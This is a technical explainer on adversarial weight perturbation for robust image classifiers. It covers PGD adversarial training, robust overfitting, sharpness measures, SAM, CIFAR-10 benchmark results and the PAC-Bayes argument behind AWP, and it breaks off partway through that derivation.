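# Adversarial weight perturbation and robust generalisation: PAC-Bayes bounds and Gaussian weight noise

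## Adversarial training and the loss as a function of the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a method for training neural networks to withstand attacks on their inputs. It extends adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs that an attack has already altered. Networks trained this way resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones. AWP narrows this gap by moving the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss before each update, which steers training towards weights where the loss also stays low nearby. The theoretical justification for AWP is a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical guarantee on how networks perform on new data. But that bound contains an average over random changes to the weights, while AWP searches for the worst change. Drawing random noise takes very little computation, which raises the question of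 whether noise could replace the search. Answering it requires knowing what adversarial training minimises and what it means for a loss to be flat or sharp around a set of weights.

### Attacks and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

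A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. When the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the allowed perturbations δ form an L-infinity ball of radius ε = 8/255, which means the attacker can choose all 3,072 entries of δ freely as long as none exceeds 8/255 in size. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the network's weights.

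Write f_w for the network with weights w, and ℓ for the loss on one example, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The robust loss on a training set of n examples is

$$\hat R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

and the robust loss on the distribution D from which the data come is

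$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the developer seeks weights w that minimise R̂(w), while an attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss for those weights. R(w) is the quantity that matters in use. It cannot be computed exactly, but it can be estimated on held-out test images.

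The inner maximum has no formula either, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value that has moved outside the ball, and repeats. Ten steps of size 2/255 are common on CIFAR-10. The developer then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images.

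This last step might not lower the maximum, since the best attack changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth losses and exact maximisers, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction of descent for the maximum itself. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the robust training loss fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that PGD comes close to the highest loss that gradient-based attacks can reach, though it doesn't rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss.

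Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

### The robust generalisation gap

The robust generalisation gap is the difference in robust loss, or robust accuracy, between the training data and new data. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* to reduce this gap. Without AWP, they adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). It finished with 84% robust accuracy on the training set and 43% on the test set, a gap of 41 percentage points. They put the corresponding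 gap for ordinary training on clean images at under 10 points. These results date from 2020 and do not indicate the best robust accuracy today.

Most of that gap opened late. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Until then the training and test curves had stayed close together, but afterwards the training curve kept improving while the test curve got worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting. In their main CIFAR-10 run, with a larger network, robust test error rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end of training. Error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so monitoring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem. They also found that robust error rose on three other image datasets, with the largest increase on ImageNet, from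 62.7% to 85.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the newer algorithms of the time, and that standard regularisers such as weight decay did no better on their own. The drawback is that early stopping can leave the network undertrained. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60%, some 20 points lower than with full training, and the gap was small partly for this reason. The goal is a low R(w), which requires both a low R̂(w) and a small gap.

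The cause of robust overfitting is unsettled. Xu and Zhang (2024) wrote in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* that it was still not clearly understood.

### Slope and curvature in weight space

One possible explanation is the shape of the loss around the trained weights. With the data fixed, R̂ is a surface over the space of all possible weights. The test data define a similar but not identical surface, so the two surfaces usually have their lowest points in slightly different places. A small shift between them raises the test loss at the trained weights only a little if the training surface is flat around its minimum, but can raise it a lot if the surface is sharp.

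A network with only two weights is enough to define the terms. Suppose its robust training loss is

$$\hat R(w_1,w_2) = 0.2 + 4w_1^2 + w_2^2.$$

The gradient is the vector of slopes, here (8w₁, 2w₂). It points in the direction of steepest ascent and vanishes at the minimum, (0, 0). The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along its principal directions, in this case 8 and 2. The top eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest of them, 8. The trace, tr(H), is their sum, 10. For a small change v in the weights, the gradient g and the Hessian together predict the new loss:

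$$\hat R(w+v) \approx \hat R(w) + g^\top v + \tfrac12 v^\top H v.$$

The formula is exact for the toy loss but is a local approximation for a real network. The approximation is rougher than usual because the maximum over attacks and the ReLU units both create kinks in the loss surface.

### Two definitions of sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance r of the current weights:

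$$\max_{\|v\|\le r} \hat R(w+v) - \hat R(w).$$

Average sharpness is the expected rise under Gaussian weight noise, a random vector u whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\hat R(w+u)\big] - \hat R(w).$$

In both definitions the attacker chooses δ after the weights change, since R̂(w+v) has its own maximum over δ. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the link between flatness and the robust generalisation gap because they reused adversarial examples computed for the original weights, which badly underestimates the loss at the new ones.

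At the toy network's minimum, with r = 0.1, the worst perturbation lies entirely along w₁, the steep direction, and raises the loss by 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. In general, the worst-case sharpness at a minimum is about ½r²λ_max. The average sharpness is the expected rise in loss under the noise. Each squared coordinate of the noise has expectation σ², so this rise is 4σ² + σ² = 5σ², or ½σ²tr(H). With σ ≈ 0.071, the noise has a root-mean-square length of 0.1, the same as r, and the average sharpness is 0.025.

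Worst-case and average sharpness depend on different features of the loss surface. If the curvature along w₂ rises from 2 to 6, the worst-case sharpness stays at 0.04 while the average rises to 0.035. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove more generally that, for small perturbations and among weights that already minimise the loss, minimising the worst case selects those with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue, while minimising the average selects those with the smallest Hessian trace.

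Away from a minimum, the slope also affects the worst-case sharpness but not the average. At the point (0.1, 0.1) of the original toy loss, the worst-case sharpness for r = 0.1 is about 0.12, three times its value at the minimum, because the perturbation can follow the slope uphill. The average is still 0.025, because noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill and the slope terms cancel.

### How long a Gaussian vector is

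Comparing the two measures fairly requires matching r to σ, and for that one needs the length of the noise. With d weights, the expected squared length is the sum of d terms, each equal to σ²:

$$\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[u_i^2] = d\sigma^2.$$

So the noise vector's typical length is about σ√d. When d is large, nearly every draw has a length close to this, because the standard deviation of the length stays at about σ/√2 as d grows. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so noise with σ = 0.001 in each weight has a length of about 3.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. But its component along any fixed direction is typically no bigger than σ, which is 0.001 here.

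Wen and colleagues define their average slightly differently, rescaling each draw to length r, so the worst case over the ball is never smaller than the average. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so this inequality isn't guaranteed for it, although the two kinds of noise behave almost alike in high dimensions.

### Why perturbations scale with the weights

Both definitions have a defect when r and σ are fixed numbers, because rescaling the weights can change a network's sharpness without changing the function it computes. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. A developer can therefore multiply one layer's weights, and any biases, by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without affecting the network's predictions. The robust loss and robust generalisation gap also stay the same, but the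 sharpness changes.

A second two-weight network shows this. Let it compute w₂·ReLU(w₁x), and train it on the single example x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² without an attacker. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function and both have zero loss. The Hessians at the two points are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

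The top eigenvalue goes from 2 to 100.01, and so does the trace.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that for any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian isn't zero, this trick can produce an equivalent network whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace. Their argument for worst-case sharpness is more direct. They shrink one layer until its weight vector has length r and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A perturbation of length r can then erase the shrunken layer, leaving a network that gives the same output for every image, so any good network can be made to look terrible by this measure.

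The effect appears in robust networks of realistic size. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a top eigenvalue of 1990. Scaling the weights up by a factor of two lowered the eigenvalue to 505, and scaling them down by two raised it to 7936, both close to the factor of four that the theory predicts. Robustness did not change. Such rescaling is even easier in the many image networks that use batch normalisation, which standardises the values passing through it. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the layer before it, so the next layer needs no adjustment.

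The remedy is to measure perturbations against the weights they alter. Wu and colleagues limit the perturbation v_l of each layer l to a fixed share γ of the length of that layer's weights:

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

When a layer's weights grow tenfold, its allowed perturbations also grow tenfold, and the perturbed networks compute the same functions as before. The limit on perturbation size has to apply to each layer separately, because a single limit on the whole weight vector would still let a perturbation cancel all the weights in a small layer. Gaussian noise likewise needs a separate σ for each layer, proportional to the norm of that layer's weights.

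Stutz and colleagues use these relative balls for both of their flatness measures. In each layer, they allow random perturbations with a norm of up to 0.5 times that of the weights, but limit worst-case perturbations to 0.00075 times.

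## How adversarial weight perturbation works

AWP trains a network on the highest robust loss near its current weights, rather than on the loss at those weights. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang start from the robust training loss and add the amount by which it rises under a weight perturbation v:

$$\hat R(w) + \big[\hat R(w+v) - \hat R(w)\big] = \hat R(w+v).$$

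If v is the worst perturbation of the allowed size, the bracket is the worst-case sharpness, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Solving the problem takes only a small addition to ordinary adversarial training.

### One training step

The developer draws a batch of m training images and sets v to zero. Each image then goes through the usual PGD attack, typically with ten steps:

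$$x_i' \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i' + \eta_1\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i'}\,\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here η₁ is the step size, and Π_ε clips the image back into the ball of allowed perturbations. Since v is still zero, the attack targets the current network.

The weights come next. Write L_B(w) for the average loss on the attacked batch, and g_l for the part of its gradient that belongs to layer l. The perturbation moves uphill in each layer:

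$$v_l \leftarrow \Pi_\gamma\Big(v_l + \eta_2\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\Big).$$

Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps its direction and discards its size, so a layer with a steep loss doesn't get a longer step than a layer with a shallow one. The projection Π_γ shortens v_l to γ‖w_l‖ if it has grown longer than that. By default AWP takes a single step with η₂ = γ. Starting from zero, this step ends exactly at the limit, so the projection has nothing to do and the formula reduces to

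$$v_l = \gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$

Finally, the developer computes the gradient of the batch loss at the perturbed weights w + v, takes a descent step with learning rate η₃, and removes v:

$$w \leftarrow (w+v) - \eta_3\,\nabla L_B(w+v) - v \;=\; w - \eta_3\,\nabla L_B(w+v).$$

The network therefore never keeps the perturbation. It moves from its original weights, but in a direction computed at a worse point nearby. In pseudocode, with the default settings:

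```
for each batch of m images:
    # attack the inputs: a separate perturbation for each image
    for each image i:
        x'[i] = x[i] + random start inside the epsilon-ball
        repeat 10 times:
            x'[i] = clip(x'[i] + eta1 * sign(input gradient of loss i at w))

    # attack the weights: one perturbation for the whole batch
    g = weight gradient of the mean loss on x', at w
    for each layer l:
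        v[l] = gamma * norm(w[l]) * g[l] / norm(g[l])

    # update the original weights
    h = weight gradient of the mean loss on x', at w + v
    w = w - eta3 * h
```

The two-weight loss 0.2 + 4w₁² + w₂² shows how computing the gradient at w + v changes the update. At the point (0.1, 0.1) the gradient is (0.8, 0.2), so an ordinary descent step with a learning rate of 0.05 leads to (0.06, 0.09). For the adversarial step, the two weights are treated as one layer and the perturbation has length 0.1, which is far larger relative to the weights than in practice. The ascent step gives v ≈ (0.097, 0.024), and the gradient at w + v is about (1.58, 0.25). Applying this gradient to the original weights leads to (0.021, 0.088). The perturbation almost doubles the step along the steep direction but lengthens it by only about a quarter along the shallow one.

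The extra pull comes from the curvature, since for small perturbations

$$\nabla L_B(w+v) \approx g + Hv,$$

where H is the Hessian of the batch loss. Ordinary gradient descent uses only g. AWP adds Hv, which is large where the loss curves sharply along v, and it gets this information without ever computing the Hessian.

The default algorithm generates the adversarial images x′ at the weights w but reuses them to compute the last gradient at w + v. Wu, Xia and Wang criticised earlier studies of flatness for the same shortcut. The error should be much smaller here because v is tiny. The algorithm can also alternate between the two attacks, attacking the images again at w + v and then recomputing v.

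### Why the whole batch shares one weight perturbation

Each image has its own perturbation δᵢ, but all images in a batch share the same weight perturbation v. An attacker can alter each image separately because changing one doesn't affect the loss on another. The network has only one set of weights, so any change to them affects the loss on every image. The maximum over v therefore has to stay outside the average over images.

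Giving each example its own weight perturbation would measure something other than the sharpness of the training loss. Take a network with a single weight w and two training examples, whose losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their average is 1 + w², which is nearly flat around its minimum at w = 0. A shared perturbation of size 0.1 from that minimum raises the average loss from 1 to 1.01. With separate worst-case perturbations, −0.1 for the first example and +0.1 for the second, the average rises to 1.21. Almost all of that increase comes from the slopes of the individual losses, which cancel in the average when the perturbation is shared.

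A separate perturbation for each image would also take a lot of computation and memory. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and a batch of 128 images, the perturbations would contain about 1.4 billion numbers per step.

In practice, AWP computes a new v for each batch, and only the examples in that batch share it. The objective is defined with the worst v over the whole training set, but finding that v would take a pass through all the data for every update.

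### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In the same year, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced nearly the same weight step for ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has no attacker on the inputs. With L̂(w) for the average loss on unperturbed training data, it solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le r}\ \hat L(w+v) + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

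where the last term is ordinary weight decay. Foret and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by treating the loss as linear near w:

$$\hat L(w+v) \approx \hat L(w) + g^\top v.$$

Only the last term depends on v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most r‖g‖, and it reaches this value when v points along the gradient and has the full length r:

$$v = r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

AWP's default step uses the same solution but limits each layer separately, replacing r with γ‖w_l‖ and g with g_l. The original version of SAM uses a single r for the whole weight vector (0.05 is a good default), so it lacks AWP's protection against the rescaling of layers.

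SAM and AWP both treat the perturbation v as fixed when computing the gradient of the loss at w + v. Because v depends on w, the exact gradient has another term for how v changes with w, which SAM drops to save computation. By Danskin's theorem, SAM's gradient would still be exact if v were the true maximiser, but v is only a first-order estimate. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues restored the term and were surprised to find that performance got worse.

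SAM improved accuracy on clean images. With basic data augmentation and 200 epochs of training, it cut the test error of a WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer image network, from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on the 100-class CIFAR-100. Each SAM update needs two gradient computations where ordinary training needs one, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs.

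They also found that, when a batch was split across several processors, SAM worked better if each processor computed its own v from its own share of the images. This suggests that, at least in ordinary training, separate perturbations for smaller groups may work better than one shared by the whole batch.

### Robust accuracy in 2020

Wu, Xia and Wang tested AWP by adding it to five existing training methods on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.005. Besides plain adversarial training, they used:

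- TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions change under attack
- MART, which puts extra weight on examples that the network misclassifies
- adversarial pre-training, which fine-tunes a network that has already trained on other images
- RST, which adds unlabelled images and labels them with an ordinary classifier

They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for the last two and a deeper WideResNet-34-10 for the others. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth only queries its outputs. Including the fourth guards against mistaking a network for robust when its gradients are merely useless to an attacker.

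| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy without AWP | AutoAttack accuracy with AWP | Clean accuracy without AWP | Clean accuracy with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

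AWP raised robust accuracy in every case, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. These were the best AutoAttack results at the time, with and without additional data. The figures come from the checkpoint with the highest test robustness in each run, which probably inflates all of them a little.

Some of the 3.1-point gain over TRADES could come from differences in training, because the 53.08% baseline is the leaderboard score of the original TRADES network, which used a slightly smaller ε of 0.031. But these differences are unlikely to explain much of the gain, since it was nearly the same under a 20-step PGD attack, from 56.33% to 59.27%.

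AWP improved robust accuracy much more at the end of training than at the best checkpoint. In a separate experiment, Wu, Xia and Wang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, five times with AWP and five times without, and tested it with 20-step PGD. AWP raised final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.44% to 54.73%, but raised accuracy at the best checkpoint of each run only from 52.79% to 55.39%.

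Without AWP, robust accuracy fell by more than eight points between the best epoch and the last, compared with less than one point with it. Most of the ten-point difference at the last epoch therefore reflects robust overfitting, which AWP nearly eliminated. Early stopping also recovers most of the lost accuracy, without extra computation, and AWP's advantage over it was about 2.6 points. In the same experiment, L1 and L2 penalties on the weights and two forms of data augmentation did not meaningfully improve on early stopping.

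AWP also raised the best robust accuracy on other datasets, from 53.36% to 59.12% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from 27.22% to 30.71% on CIFAR-100. It helped against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of δ as well.

The PreAct ResNet-18 became more robust on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 85.57% to 82.00%. Clean accuracy rose on SVHN, and on all three datasets under the Euclidean limit. Wu, Xia and Wang suggest that the trade-off appears when the task is harder.

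### Perturbation size, extra steps and cost

The most important setting is the relative perturbation size γ. On CIFAR-10, values between 0.001 and 0.005 clearly improved both plain adversarial training and TRADES, although the best value differed between them. A perturbation of at most 0.5% of the norm of each layer's weights is therefore enough. With a much smaller γ, AWP has little effect. At γ = 0.02, the robust generalisation gap was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test data because the network had become too hard to train.

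The upper end of the useful range is less certain. Wu, Xia and Wang report the same ResNet-18 results with γ = 0.01 in one place and γ = 0.005 in another. A separate sweep showed benefits up to γ = 0.01.

Searching more thoroughly for the worst weight perturbation barely improved test robustness. Five or ten ascent steps on the weights did about as well as one. Alternating two or three times between attacking the images and perturbing the weights brought only slight gains and took considerably more computation. This suggests that the loss is close enough to linear over such short distances for one step to achieve most of the possible increase. The experiment doesn't establish that one step finds the true maximum, because it compared the networks' final robustness, not the loss each search reached.

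AWP also adds little computation. An adversarial training step with a ten-step attack already needs eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds a twelfth, an increase of 9%, which is close to the measured rise in training time of about 8%. Replacing AWP with random noise would remove only that extra computation, so it would cut training time by about a twelfth at most. The saving would be far larger in SAM, where the search for a weight perturbation accounts for half of all gradient computations.

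### AWP and the leading methods since

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since 2020. In April 2026, the top score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, was 73.71%. The two AWP entries ranked 33rd (RST and AWP, 60.04%) and 56th (TRADES and AWP, 56.17%). The leaderboard is no longer complete, however. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on it, none of them published after 2024. It lacks a higher score of 74.97%, which Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

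Synthetic training images account for much of this progress. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated up to 50 million extra images with a diffusion model and reached 70.69%. They trained with TRADES and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the same approach with 300 million synthetic images to train the network at the top of RobustBench. The vision transformer also follows this approach closely. None of the three includes weight perturbation in its listed training settings.

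A likely reason is that synthetic data solves much of the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that their generated images eliminated robust overfitting, and AWP's largest gains also came from reducing it. Similarly, in the 2020 results for RST, which already trained on extra images, AWP added only half a point under AutoAttack. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would train one of the leading networks with and without AWP on the same synthetic data.

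AWP still appears in recent research. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists it alongside a later method that adapts the perturbations across layers. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) include it among the remedies for robust overfitting, though they consider the synthetic-data recipe arguably the most effective so far. RobustBench does not record which of its other entries used AWP as one component.

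Scores have improved much less without extra or synthetic images. The best WideResNet-34-10 trained without them on RobustBench scored 58.04%, and Huang and colleagues reached 57.71% with the same architecture by training it to imitate the internal features of a diffusion model. Both are within two percentage points of the 56.17% that TRADES with AWP achieved in 2020.

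## The PAC-Bayes bound on robust loss and where the worst case enters

The theoretical argument for AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* replaces the average in a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust loss with a maximum. The bound carries over easily from ordinary training, but replacing the average requires several corrections, and even the corrected argument justifies less than the paper claims.

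### McAllester's theorem

If a developer fixes a network's weights before looking at the training data, the losses on the training images are independent measurements of the network's expected loss on new data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is likely to fall below that expected loss. With 50,000 images and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the average training loss by at most 0.0055 with 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't apply to a trained network, because training selects weights that do well on those particular images.

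PAC-Bayes bounds extend the guarantee to trained networks, at a price that depends on how much the data influenced the weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They use two probability distributions over weights. The developer must fix the prior P before seeing the data, but can choose the posterior Q afterwards in any way at all. Despite the names, Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

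$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that were improbable under P.

The version of McAllester's theorem that Foret and colleagues use applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − τ over the draw of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

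$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\tau)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

If Q equals P, the square root is about 0.012 for n = 50,000 and τ = 0.05, which is close to the guarantee for a fixed network. The theorem bounds the average loss of networks drawn at random from Q, so applying it to a single deployed network requires a further assumption.

### A sketch of the proof

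Let Δ(w) be the amount by which R(w) exceeds R̂(w), or zero if it doesn't. For fixed weights, Hoeffding's inequality gives P(Δ(w) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²). Integrating this over t shows that, on average over training sets S,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{2(n-1)\Delta(w)^2}\big] \le n.$$

The next step averages over weights drawn from the prior. Because P doesn't depend on the training set, the two averages can go in either order, and the result is still at most n. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − τ,

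$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{2(n-1)\Delta(w)^2}\big] \le \frac{n}{\tau}.$$

To get from the prior to the posterior, the proof uses an inequality that holds for any function φ and any Q, and that follows from the concavity of the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}].$$

Setting φ = 2(n − 1)Δ² gives

$$2(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta^2] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n}{\tau}.$$

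The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives the theorem.

The proof introduces the posterior Q only after it has dealt with the randomness of the training set, so the theorem holds for every Q at once, including one chosen using the training data. The prior P must not depend on that data. If it did, the swap of the two averages would fail, and the rest of the proof relies on that swap.

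### Why the theorem also covers robust loss

The proof requires only that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that, for fixed weights, its values on different training examples are independent. Wu, Xia and Wang take ℓ to be the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. The maximum of this loss over the allowed attacks is also 0 or 1, and it depends on only one example because each image has its own attack. The theorem therefore holds for the robust loss in the same form, with no extra penalty. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives a closely related bound for any bounded adversarial loss.

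As in the definition of average sharpness, each noisy network faces its own attack. This complicates proving a bound for a single network, as Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) did in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Their proof had to limit how much a change in the weights can alter the output under attack. The original and perturbed networks have different worst inputs, so comparing them seems to involve changing both the weights and the input. They showed that the gap between the two worst cases is never larger than the gap between the networks at one of the two worst inputs. A limit for ordinary inputs therefore carries over to attacked ones.

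*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) gives a different kind of guarantee, because its attacker targets a weighted majority vote over all the classifiers in Q instead of each classifier drawn from Q. It also replaces the worst perturbation with randomly sampled ones, and measures either the average error or whether any of several samples causes an error. Both quantities are at most the usual robust error of the majority vote, so a bound on them is a weaker guarantee than a bound on robust error.

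The theorem still differs from practice in two ways. First, it needs a bounded loss, while adversarial training minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. A misclassified input has a correct-label probability of at most ½, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The robust error is therefore at most the robust cross-entropy divided by ln 2, so low cross-entropy on the training set still implies low error there. Second, developers estimate the inner maximum with PGD, and a bound computed from PGD errors on the training set covers only PGD errors on new data.

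### The three terms of the bound

Turning the theorem into a statement about weight noise requires specific distributions. Take the prior N(0, σ²I), centred on zero, and the posterior N(w, σ²I), centred on the trained weights. A draw from the posterior is w + u, where u is Gaussian weight noise. The two densities have the same normalising constant, so

$$\ln\frac{Q(w+u)}{P(w+u)} = \frac{\|w+u\|^2-\|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|w\|^2+2w^\top u}{2\sigma^2}.$$

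The noise has mean zero, so the last term averages out, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this choice for ordinary training and split the noisy training loss into two parts. For the robust loss, the same split gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \le \underbrace{\hat R(w)}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)}_{\text{average sharpness}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(n/\tau)}{2(n-1)}}}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

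Their version has a looser penalty, 4√((KL + ln(2n/τ))/n), which is nearly six times as large when the KL divergence dominates.

Increasing the noise scale σ reduces the penalty term, because a wider posterior overlaps more with the prior, but it usually raises the average sharpness term. The bound therefore guarantees good generalisation only if the network's robust loss rises little on average under noise that is large compared with its weights.

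This is why Neyshabur and colleagues argue that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels and others with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. In some comparisons, the networks trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness. At the same average sharpness, however, they had larger norms, so sharpness and norms together distinguished the two groups. But on handwritten digits, the combination failed to explain why generalisation kept improving as networks grew beyond 128 hidden units.

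### Replacing the average with a maximum

Wu, Xia and Wang set the noise in proportion to the length of the weight vector, σ = α‖w‖. The KL divergence becomes

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2\|w\|^2} = \frac{1}{2\alpha^2},$$

which is the same for every network. Only the training loss and the average sharpness then vary from one network to another. To connect these to AWP, they observe that an average can't exceed a maximum:

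$$\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)] \le \max_u \hat R(w+u).$$

AWP minimises the worst-case loss, so they conclude that it controls the bound.

The AWP paper prints the constant as 1/(2α), but it should be 1/(2α²), as the general formula in Neyshabur and colleagues shows. When each weight wᵢ has its own noise scale σᵢ, the KL divergence is the sum of wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²), and setting every σᵢ to α‖w‖ gives 1/(2α²). The paper also prints the bound once with the logarithm outside the division by n. Both look like misprints, and neither affects the argument, since the penalty is constant either way. The missing square greatly changes the size of the penalty, though, because α is tiny.

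### Gaussian noise has no maximum length

The maximum in this inequality is over all u, because Gaussian noise can have any length. It therefore covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that misclassify almost every image, so the inequality, though true, is too loose to be useful. AWP instead minimises the maximum over a small neighbourhood of w.

Foret and colleagues supply the repair in their proof of a similar bound for SAM. The length of Gaussian noise in d dimensions is close to σ√d, and a standard tail bound makes this precise:

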